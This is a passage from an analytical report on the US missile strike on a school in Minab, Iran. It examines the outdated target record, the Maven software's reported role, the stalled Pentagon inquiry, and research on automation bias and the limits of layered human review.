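Who has to explain the mistake depends on whether CENTCOM requested vetting. If it never did, the command has to explain why a commander with old files chose not to use the procedure designed for them. If the agencies did vet the school and passed it, they have to explain why they missed a fence, three entrances and a note written by one of their own analysts. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career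 field, neglected during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. These comments are in slight tension, since a commander can order a check only if someone is trained to carry it out.

Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally have looked over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. This gave staff another chance to catch the error, but without an older image beside the current one, they would have had little reason to doubt the label. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post that nobody had discussed or cross-checked this target with the Israeli military. Their statement doesn't establish whether Israel knew about the school, and it helps to distance Israeli forces from the strike.

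The no-strike list should have caught the error independently of the target file. Keeping the list current was part of the work of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office set up in late 2022 at the direction of Congress. Hegseth cut the office sharply after he became defense secretary (Michigan Public, 2026). Bryant, who joined the office in 2024 as chief of civilian harm assessments, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work updating the lists. A second former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of the staff reductions and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

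That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The reductions are well established, but Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there. The school had existed for years by then, under several administrations, and no one had corrected the target record. About a year before the war began, the cuts removed some of the people whose job was to look for such errors, but they did not create this one. It is impossible to say whether those people would have reached Minab in time, since they would have had schools, hospitals and mosques all over the world to check. A search of business listings near the targets in the Iran war plan would have been a sensible place to start.

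Bryant is a critic of the administration and a former member of the office, so he has a personal stake. But he spoke under his own name about work he had been close to, which makes his account of the list stronger than most of the anonymous testimony.

### Approval and launch

By the time the target reached the people who approved the strike and fired the missiles, they had little chance of discovering the school. Military lawyers review CENTCOM's target list, and according to Albergotti's sources, the school would have been removed if anyone had identified it as one. Like the lawyer in the warehouse case, these lawyers could give sound advice based on the information they had, but that information described a naval building that no longer existed. Someone with the authority to do so then approved the strike, but the published accounts do not say who it was or how long the decision took.

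The error also made the strike look less risky. A planner who expects children in a building may choose to attack it at night, when nobody is there. The time of day would have mattered much less for an ordinary naval building, so the planners had no particular reason to notice that the attack would fall on a Saturday morning in Iran, when the classrooms were full.

US Navy crews who fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships work from coordinates and cannot see the target, so the sailors who launched this one were less able to stop the strike than anyone earlier in the chain. The team behind the Kabul strike had eight hours of live video and still missed a child. In Minab, live video of the schoolyard in the hour before the strike would have shown parents arriving to collect their children, but there is no public evidence that anyone was watching.

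According to Military Times, a central question in the inquiries that followed was "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" The reports suggest that many people handled the record and several had a duty to check it. They do not identify anyone who compared the label with the building and judged the label still correct. An American official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

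### Human error or too much trust in AI

In March, The New York Times reported that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, but that officials considered this unlikely and attributed the strike to a human error common in wartime. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who study satellite photos and build target lists before a war. They pointed out that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was known and stationary.

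By September, the Pentagon's internal investigation had attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI, according to *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

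Before Bloomberg's report, the Arms Control Association called AI's role unclear but also wrote that a preliminary CENTCOM assessment had found the school on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision. The New York Times' account of the preliminary findings does not mention such a list, so the association's claim is weak support for Bloomberg's report.

How much these accounts conflict depends on what "recommended" means. If it means that Maven examined an image, classified the school as a naval building and proposed it as a new target, that would be a machine error and would contradict the March accounts. This reading also fits poorly with the other evidence, because the DIA had labeled the building as military long before the war, so no program needed to discover it.

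More plausibly, Maven took the existing record from the database and proposed the site for attack, perhaps with a suggested priority and weapon. In that case both accounts can be true. People wrote the entry, failed to update it and left the analyst's note in a separate tool. The software then presented their mistake as a current recommendation. Displaying an old record on a modern map can make it look up to date, and reviewers may have assumed that a system with so many data feeds had already checked the building against recent information.

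On this reading, AI contributed to the strike even though the original mistake was human, but it did not pick out the school by itself. An error leads to a strike only if it reaches people who act on it. The March accounts were mainly about where the error came from, while excessive trust in AI concerns how it reached those people.

It is still uncertain whether AI changed the outcome. The Belgrade reviewers approved a wrong file without any AI, and if the Minab building was already on a list for the first day, officers might have struck it in the same way using older software. But the faster system could have mattered by increasing the number of targets struck that day. Military Times reported that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and enabled the United States to hit its 1,000 targets. With a slower process, CENTCOM might have attacked only the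 missile sites and air defenses that day and left a low-priority naval compound for later. By then the pupils would have been at home, because Iran had closed its schools. This is speculation, and it would be wrong if planners had prepared the Minab strike by hand months earlier.

The later account deserves more weight as evidence of what the inquiry found, because officials made the March statements within three weeks of the strike and stressed that their findings were preliminary. But both explanations serve someone's interests. Blaming "human error" protects a program the Pentagon depends on, while blaming "too much trust in AI" can draw attention away from commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings. The explanations also overlap, since trusting the system too much is itself a human error.

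David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it doesn't show how far that person relied on the software. To settle that, investigators would have to establish when the school first entered Maven, what the platform displayed beside it and whether the reviewers opened the underlying record. Maven's data tags may help the military answer at least some of these questions.

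### Whether software could have caught the change

Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The military already had computer-vision tools that compare satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. A new fence, missing watchtowers and a sports field are large, lasting changes, and the tools would very probably have flagged some of them by comparing images from 2013 and 2016.

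But reviewers usually asked for such a comparison only after noticing something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for one in the Minab case. This practice has the same circular flaw as optional vetting, because reviewers who noticed nothing had no reason to ask. Running the comparison automatically on every old record would remove that problem.

Automated image comparison would create a different problem, because many of its alerts would be trivial. Military bases put up fences and repaint walls all the time, and they can have sports fields too. An analyst who received an alert would still have to work out that the building had become a school. Some targeting experts have suggested an automated check against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. This might have worked better for Minab than image comparison, since a public listing could have identified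 the building as a school. It would work less well where maps are poor or where an enemy has an incentive to label its bases falsely.

However, detection was not the only obstacle. An analyst had already found the change in 2019, and CNN's source said a surveillance tool had also picked it up. Another alert in an unconnected system would have made no difference. Connecting the systems would not have been enough either if commanders had bypassed the new alert as they reportedly bypassed the others. A message that a particular building now appears to be a school is much harder to dismiss than a general notice that a record is old, but someone working under a deadline still has to stop and read it.

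CENTCOM has since expanded its use of AI to verify target intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Such a check could have saved the school only if its result had appeared in the target file itself and held up the strike until a named person had resolved it.

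## The US military inquiry into the Minab strike

The public still does not know who should have corrected the Minab record or which commander approved the strike. A military investigator has interviewed people involved and submitted a report that may answer both questions, but by early December 2026 the Pentagon did not appear to have published it, disciplined anyone, paid compensation or formally accepted responsibility. American officials defend AI-assisted targeting by saying that humans make the decisions, which is much less reassuring if the military cannot or will not say who made a mistaken decision.

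### From the first findings to the delayed report

An American official told the Associated Press that when the news broke, the military knew it had carried out strikes in the area, though it took longer to verify Iran's claim about a school. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Reuters had learned by 5 March of an initial inquiry that pointed to US forces. In September, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), citing officials involved in the inquiry, reported that the Americans knew within hours that they were responsible.

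On 11 March officials told reporters that outdated data was the likely cause. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported the same day that a formal investigation had begun and would take months, with interviews of everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. Pentagon leaders said they had assigned it to a general from outside CENTCOM, whom they have not named. But Admiral Cooper had ordered the investigation, and in April the report went for review to his command, which had struck the school.

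In May Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was nearly complete. Adam Smith, the top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, complained that the United States had not taken responsibility after 80 days. He said that after earlier mistaken strikes the Pentagon had accepted initial responsibility before its investigators finished. Cooper answered that the school was "located on an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] cruise missile base" and that the case was "more complex than the average strike", Al-Monitor (2026) reported. If he is right about the missiles, the base may have been a more urgent target than the low-priority naval compound described in other accounts. That could explain an attack on the base on the first day of the war, but not an attack on a building that had been outside the base's fence for about ten years.

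*Pentagon*, a June NBC News report by Kube and Tsirkin, quoted a person familiar with the inquiry who said CENTCOM had completed it and who feared Hegseth would classify the results. Later that month, Hegseth said the inquiry's report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". In July a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was "ongoing". These statements are compatible if the investigator had finished but the command had not finished its review. The command can also put off questions for as long as its review continues.

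In March, President Trump blamed Iran for the strike. In June he said "mistakes are made; war is nasty", but also "I don't think it was us." Cohen reported that by July Trump accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but doubted that there could ever be "a conclusive report". Any published finding of American fault would contradict some of these statements, so Pentagon leaders have a political reason to delay.

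On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to provide the inquiry's status and a release date by 26 October, according to EconoTimes. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The elections have passed without any known release.

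### The damage assessment that nobody ordered

Investigators also lacked a standard piece of evidence, the third and final phase of the American battle damage assessment. Analysts completed the first two phases within a week of the strike. Those phases covered basic questions, such as whether the missiles had hit and damaged the intended target, and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third phase, analysts review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider campaign. The DIA almost always does this work. Three sources told Cohen that the third phase nearly always follows immediately after a noteworthy strike, but by early July nobody had ordered it for Minab.

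A third-phase review would have combined the old and new images of the compound with any other information the agencies held on it, perhaps including the analyst's 2019 note. It could have shown how much the government as a whole knew about the building on the morning of the strike. The question about the wider campaign also matters because, if destroying the compound did little to weaken Iran, there was less reason to hit it on the first day without a fresh check. One source said the review would not have determined who was at fault, but investigators could have used it as evidence.

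A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase. The official said the initial review had shown the need for a thorough inquiry by people outside CENTCOM and any other agency with a role in the strike, and that the inquiry and the third phase could not run at the same time. The concern about independence is sound, because the DIA maintained the faulty record and its analysts would have been assessing their own agency's work. But the DIA had already taken part in the earlier phases, and investigators could have read a third-phase report with that conflict in mind. One of Cohen's sources said the third phase and the independent investigation could have gone ahead together.

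Commanders who are still choosing targets can also learn from damage assessments in a way they cannot from a fault-finding inquiry. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although the war was continuing and others could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes. Restricting witness statements can protect an investigation, for example by preventing witnesses from adjusting their stories to match, but that is a weaker reason for withholding the practical lessons from officers planning the next strikes.

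The sources suspected a political motive. A year earlier, a third-phase assessment by the DIA had found that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contrary to Trump's claim. The agency had started that assessment without an express request from CENTCOM. After the press reported the findings, the White House and Hegseth were angry with the agency's leaders, and its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. This would explain why the DIA did not begin a Minab review on its own initiative, though Cohen does not report any order forbidding one.

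### Failures that went back years

The official who defended the inquiry also told Cohen that it was delayed after April because reviewers needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That is plausible, since the analyst who wrote the 2019 note may have left the government. The people who later reviewed the site, managed the databases and developed the targets also worked for different organizations, and a general appointed by CENTCOM may have had little authority over some of them.

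However, the Belgrade error also involved several agencies, and American officials explained it in detail within eleven weeks. The Pentagon accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike in less than a month. The age of the failures is also no reason to withhold whose missile it was, which analysts had largely settled in the first week.

If the official's description is right, it would be unfair to blame one officer for the whole failure. The last person to handle the record may have received an entry that several reviewers had already approved, and may not have had access to the tool that held the analyst's note. Punishing that person would not hold accountable whoever left the databases unconnected.

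Still, the people involved in a long chain of mistakes are not all equally at fault. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings had a far better chance to prevent the strike than the analyst had in 2019. If investigators describe everything as one breakdown of process, as they did after Kabul, they will obscure that difference. The Pentagon's record suggests they might. The New York Times obtained a hidden archive on the American air war in the Middle East. In one case, from Ramadi in Iraq, forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" and struck the building he had entered. The object was a child, who died. Neither that strike nor the others described alongside it led to a finding of wrongdoing.

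According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Bloomberg's sources said the label was already outdated when Maven made its recommendation, which supports the view that the software passed on an existing error. The sources also said that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the missing assessment to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role, both more recent than the label. Senior officials, far above anyone who edited the target file, are responsible for those decisions.

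### Requests from Congress and cases in court

In March, 120 Democrats in Congress asked Hegseth whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. The Pentagon could truthfully answer yes to the second question even if a reviewer had only compared the target file with the database it came from, which is roughly what reviewers did before the Belgrade bombing. A more useful question would be what the reviewer had checked the file against.

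Twenty-five Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon again in July and set a deadline of the 20th. Their letter, published in *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), requested the complete and unredacted investigation, an unclassified version for the public, a plan of specific corrective actions, and a briefing. The senators asked whether the Pentagon had enough targeting staff, training and technical safeguards for large campaigns but did not ask it to punish anyone, which suggests that they suspected a wider failure.

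Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report. In September Representative Thomas Massie, also a Republican, filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth. Crust News reported that the resolution cites Hegseth's earlier move to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements.

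Iran's government and bereaved families have gone to court. In November, Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries* (2026) reported that the government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and the four European countries. Iranian vice-president Majid Ansari said in a Serbian news report, *Iran pokrenuo pravne postupke u SAD i četiri evropske zemlje* (2026), that some of the cases had started and officials were still registering others. Families and survivors also testified at a first civil hearing in Tehran, according to Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026). However, a Tehran court has no practical way to make CENTCOM hand over its files.

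Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court* (2026) reported on 4 December that the National Iranian American Council and eight Iranians who lost relatives in the war had asked a US federal court to rule that Trump violated the Constitution by attacking Iran without Congress's approval. The court could rule in their favor without requiring anyone to explain how the school became a target.

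### The evidence needed to assign fault

To judge who was at fault, an outside reader would need to know what each person saw, what they had a duty to check and whether they could have stopped the strike. The table lists the records that would help most.

| Evidence | What it could show | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Target file | What reviewers and the commander read about the building | US doctrine calls for one, but the Pentagon has not released it |
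| History of the database record | Who wrote the entry, who reviewed it and when | Reports describe the 2019 note and later reviews, but give no names |
| System logs | Who saw the warnings and went ahead anyway | The warnings were part of the targeting software; it is unclear whether it recorded users' responses |
| Recommendation as displayed | Whether the screen showed the record's age, a priority or a confidence score | Bloomberg's sources say Maven recommended the site; no saved copy is known |
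| Time spent on review | Whether reviewers had a real chance to notice the error | No figure is public |
| Names and powers of approvers | Who could have delayed or removed the target | CENTCOM should have this information, but has not released it |

The existing interviews could fill some of the gaps, but people forget and have reasons to remember events in their own favor. After the Belgrade bombing, the people on each end of a crucial phone call gave different accounts of it. A log with times and user names would be more reliable. The people who told Manson that Maven tags every piece of data had this sort of tracing in mind.

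The recommendation as displayed may be the hardest item to recover. If the platform did not save it, investigators cannot rely on running the software again to reproduce it, because staff may have corrected the records since February and the Pentagon has replaced the language models. Even an unchanged language model can produce different summaries of the same documents. A fair judgment could depend on what the screen showed, because an officer who clicked past a warning about this record is more at fault than one who saw an entry that looked current and had no date.

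A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on the school may have been careless, or may have been rushed by a superior who demanded hundreds of targets by the evening. Investigators would need the orders that set the pace, as well as the logs, to tell which.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, named this kind of problem in the title of her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. Many AI systems are black boxes because even their developers cannot fully explain why a given input produces a given output, and national security agencies are black boxes to the public because they work in secret. When such an agency uses AI, secrecy keeps outsiders from examining a system they would struggle to understand even if they had access.

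In the Minab case, secrecy seems to be a bigger obstacle than the opacity of the software. A reader could understand an outdated label, a note in an unconnected tool and a bypassed warning from ordinary documents, and identifying who overrode a warning doesn't require knowing how a model works. The software's opacity matters more for explaining why Maven recommended this site for the first day. If a model ranked the targets by weighing many kinds of data, investigators with full access might be able to report the school's rank but not explain it.

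Outside experts cannot test software they are not allowed to see, so when officials blame "too much trust in AI", nobody else can check whether the software's output deserved that trust. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon and CENTCOM were also restricting basic planning details that the armed services used to share with one another. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that CENTCOM had stopped announcing how many sites it hit each day. The last major Pentagon briefing on the war had been more than two months earlier.

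Some of this secrecy is justified. Officials told the newspaper that such details could help Iran aim its attacks, and a target file can reveal how agencies collect intelligence. But the senators asked for an unclassified version, and a good model is the detailed public account of the Belgrade error, which named neither officer. A similar account of Minab could cover what the record contained, which level of command set the warnings aside and what Maven displayed, without disclosing how any satellite or sensor works.

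## What several layers of human review can and cannot catch

Many people handled the Minab record before the strike, but the error still reached the crews who launched the missiles. Defenders of AI-assisted targeting point to such a chain of review as a safeguard. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes analysts who verify intelligence, legal teams who review it and commanders who make the final decision. Officials such as Cooper and Hegseth have mostly claimed more simply that a human is in the loop.

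Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in February 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, though he still expected that someone would always be accountable (The Washington Times, 2024). At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

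### What a layer of review can be

Whether more reviewers make a strike safer depends on what each of them does. They help most when they check the same fact against separate sources. At Minab, three analysts would have had separate chances to find the school if one had compared the label with a recent satellite image, another had searched Iranian business listings, and a third had looked for notes in other intelligence tools.

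Reviewers who read the same file one after another can catch a typing error, a missing page or a contradiction between two paragraphs, but they are unlikely to catch a false statement that fits everything else in the file. The reviewers who compared the Belgrade coordinates with the underlying database were doing this kind of consistency check.

Specialists such as the lawyer, the damage estimator and the weapons planner mostly check different things. If six specialists sign a file but only one has to check whether the building is still a naval base, that fact is checked only once.

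A commander's approval usually rests on all this earlier work. The commander decides on priorities and acceptable risk but does little further fact-checking. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) note that people in the American and Israeli systems have formal authority to veto every AI-generated target, but argue that incentives, political pressure and the pace of work make real control unlikely. They also attribute the identification of the Minab school to Claude, which fits poorly with the evidence that the military label was years old. Their argument about organizational pressures does not depend on that claim.

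Finally, a layer can be a person with the power to halt a strike or a whole campaign. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, argues that operators should watch for signs that a system is failing as a whole and intervene then, instead of second-guessing individual decisions under fire. Such a monitor might notice that Lavender had begun to mark police officers. The reported warnings about old Iranian records also formed a pattern that a monitor could notice, but a single wrong label among a thousand targets does not.

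### Twenty wrong targets in a thousand

Suppose analysts propose a hypothetical batch of 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. Three reviewers check every target, and each has a 70 percent chance of catching any given error. The first reviewer misses 30 percent of the errors, or six on average. If the reviewers are independent, the second misses 30 percent of those six, and the third misses 30 percent of what remains. On average, about 0.5 wrong targets get through, and more than half of such batches would have none left after review.

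Now suppose that nobody could detect 16 of the 20 errors from the files, because those 16 files describe buildings as they were years ago and nothing in them looks odd. All three reviewers miss these 16 errors and catch nearly all of the other four, so about 16 wrong targets go forward.

In general, let V be the number of errors visible in the file and H the number hidden from anyone who reads only the file. If each of n independent reviewers catches a visible error with probability c, the expected number of wrong targets left is:

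H + V × (1 − c)ⁿ

Adding reviewers shrinks the part of this sum that comes from visible errors and leaves H untouched.

| Review of 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong | Left if all 20 errors are visible | Left if only 4 are visible |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 70% | 6 | 17.2 |
| Three reviewers who each catch 70% | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| Ten reviewers who each catch 70% | Almost 0 | 16.0 |
| Three rushed reviewers who each catch 30% | 6.9 | 17.4 |
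| Three reviewers who each catch 70%, plus an outside check that finds half of what remains | 0.3 | 8.1 |

When most errors are hidden, one mediocre check against an outside source does more good than any number of extra people reading the file.

In this calculation, reviewers are independent if one reviewer missing a given error does not make the next more likely to miss it. Independence requires reviewers to use separate sources and form a view before they learn what their colleagues decided. Reviewers who all rely on the same software summary are not independent, because none of them will see information the summary leaves out.

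An average catch rate can hide the fact that reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose three reviewers all catch the same 14 easy errors and miss the same six hard ones. Each has a catch rate of 70 percent, as in the first example, but together they leave six wrong targets instead of 0.5.

Nobody has published what share of the errors in a real target list are hidden from reviewers. Mistaken strikes such as those in Belgrade and Minab are a biased sample that can make this share look higher than it is. Reviewers remove many of the visible errors, so the errors that end in a strike will be mostly hidden ones, even if hidden errors were a minority of those in the original list.

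### The time each reviewer has

American forces struck about ten times as many targets on the first day of the Iran war as was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* If the same number of people had reviewed those targets in the same period, they would have had about a tenth as much time for each one.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that militaries currently use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Other former officials thought the people behind the software may be unable to keep up. Both claims are outsiders' judgments rather than measurements.

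Adding reviewers can make the shortage of time worse. For example, if a staff had 100 working hours to review 1,000 targets, a single reviewer could spend six minutes on each, but three successive reviewers would have only two minutes apiece. If a reviewer caught 70 percent of visible errors in six minutes but only 30 percent in two, the single reviewer would miss 30 percent of them and the three together would miss 34 percent. Six minutes may also be long enough to look up an address on a public map, a check that could reveal a hidden error.

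A reviewer may check a file less carefully if they know that two colleagues will also check it, or if they see that two colleagues have already approved it. Either would further reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people and were caused partly by failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries. The units' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

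Their own experiment involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practiced on five pictures with no time limit, then had ten or seven seconds for each of ten more, with some features obscured. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

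Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent in the middle of the range and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners learning enough to trust AI before they learn its limits.

However, changing an answer is often right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to anyone who might know more. The curve therefore shows how readily people rely on AI, which is related, but not identical, to how often AI misleads them.

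In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the stakes more vivid by telling participants that they were directing drone strikes and reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant chose again before deciding whether to fire.

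The first experiment had 135 participants, and the second had 423. Although the robot had introduced itself as fallible, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases when it disagreed in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from an initial 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent in the first experiment, and from 65 percent to 41.3 percent in the second. It fell because participants' initial identifications were usually right and the robot disagreed at random, so reversing them usually produced a wrong answer.

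Participants also became more confident in their answers when the robot agreed with them, by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement contained no information. Similarly, in a chain of reviewers, each approval may make the next person more confident in a file that nobody has checked against outside evidence.

Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so their results cannot show that people defer more to a machine than to a colleague. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison, with 62 American military cadets who worked for three months in simulated command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a fictional war in which sacrificing more civilians would save more soldiers and reduce total deaths. They chose among five options, then chose again after their assistant advised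 them to minimize total deaths by sacrificing the civilians.

Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice after the assistant's advice, including 49 percent of those advised by a robot and 48 percent of those advised by a person. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original choice. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so a change was not an error, and some cadets might have changed their minds without any advice. Still, the result suggests that part of automation bias is ordinary deference to a familiar partner.

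### Cadets compared with the public

Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary adults could stand in for military personnel in the aircraft task, because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and comparing them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university.

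In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did, in 3.9 percent of all trials with an AI adviser compared with 9 percent. Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent, after adjusting for background and skill.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. That is only partly convincing, because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the label was unrelated to it. Cadets who trust such labels would do well when the labels are accurate, but badly with an overconfident program like the one the Air Force tested in 2021.

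It is also unclear why the cadets resisted bad advice. Kahn and colleagues favor West Point's teaching about AI and combat decisions as the explanation, though they say they cannot prove it. But cadets are a selected group, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier, before chatbots became common. Knowledge and experience of AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for attendance at West Point. If AI lessons were the main cause, one would expect some relationship.

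### From simulations to target review

These results show that people can defer to bad advice even when they have just formed their own view. The results do not give an error rate for CENTCOM or the Israeli military. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Participants in these experiments could not cause a death, open an intelligence report or call a colleague.

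Real review differs from review in the experiments in some ways that make it safer. A trained analyst working on a planned target may have hours and several sources, whereas participants had a few seconds and a picture. Reviews that last only seconds may also be rare. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such brief checks with Lavender, including the 20 seconds one officer described, were probably incorrect.

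Other differences make real review more dangerous. Participants did not work through hundreds of files under a commander who wanted more targets. They also received advice that was wrong about half the time, while a useful targeting system is right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier literature review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Users of a more accurate system may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even though it makes fewer of them.

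The experiments also leave out the situation closest to Minab, in which a reviewer relies on an outdated file. Kahn and colleagues point out that they measured only errors of commission. In their task, the picture usually contained the evidence needed to spot bad advice, at least in the easier rounds. A reviewer with an outdated file has no such evidence and would probably approve the target even if free of automation bias. None of the researchers tested several people reviewing the same case in turn.

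### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A reviewer who distrusts every machine warning could dismiss a correct alert that a target has become a school.

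In the aircraft task, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. They conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. The figures are probably inflated. Only about half the advice was correct, so cadets would have had to reject it nearly nine times in ten when it was correct. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the totals suggest that they counted cadets who were right from the start, and whose answer the AI supported, as rejecting the advice. They also acknowledge that cadets who did overrule the AI may have been confident in their own answer rather than distrustful of the AI.

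Reviewers can also reject valid targets. In the invented list of 1,000 targets, 980 are correct. If three independent reviewers can each veto a target and each wrongly vetoes 5 percent of the correct ones, the process discards about 140 valid targets to remove about 20 bad ones. When the bad ones include schools, many people would accept that loss. A commander under pressure to deliver targets may not, and may treat the reviewers' objections as advice rather than vetoes.

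### What could improve review

Training has the most direct support because cadets and the public differed, though that comparison cannot show which training matters. Attitudes may also play a part. *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, which describes a Lancaster University experiment with pictures of faces, reports that people with a positive view of AI may be more easily misled by it. The West Point cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but they were also more worried about its dangers and doubted that it is more accurate than people. That combination seems healthier than either enthusiasm or suspicion alone.

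Another proposal is to have reviewers record a judgment before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first or showing advice only on request, and cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overreliance in planning healthy meals. But participants in the aircraft and drone tasks gave their own answers first, and many still reversed them after seeing the advice. No group saw the advice first, so it is unclear from those experiments whether committing early helped. Doing so would at least leave a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice, provided the reviewer could judge from something other than the software's own file.

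None of these experiments tested the effect of showing reviewers how old the data is. In principle, dates help reviewers with limited time choose which files to check. If 200 of the 1,000 files are more than five years old and contain most of the hidden errors, half an hour of outside checking on each old file would take 100 hours, instead of 500 for the whole list. The benefit disappears if nearly every file has the same warning, as seems to have happened with the Iranian records.

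CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform. According to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes come closer to the outside check in the example than another signature would. But Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the official databases, and it can lead to errors of omission, because reviewers may come to treat a file without a flag as cleared.

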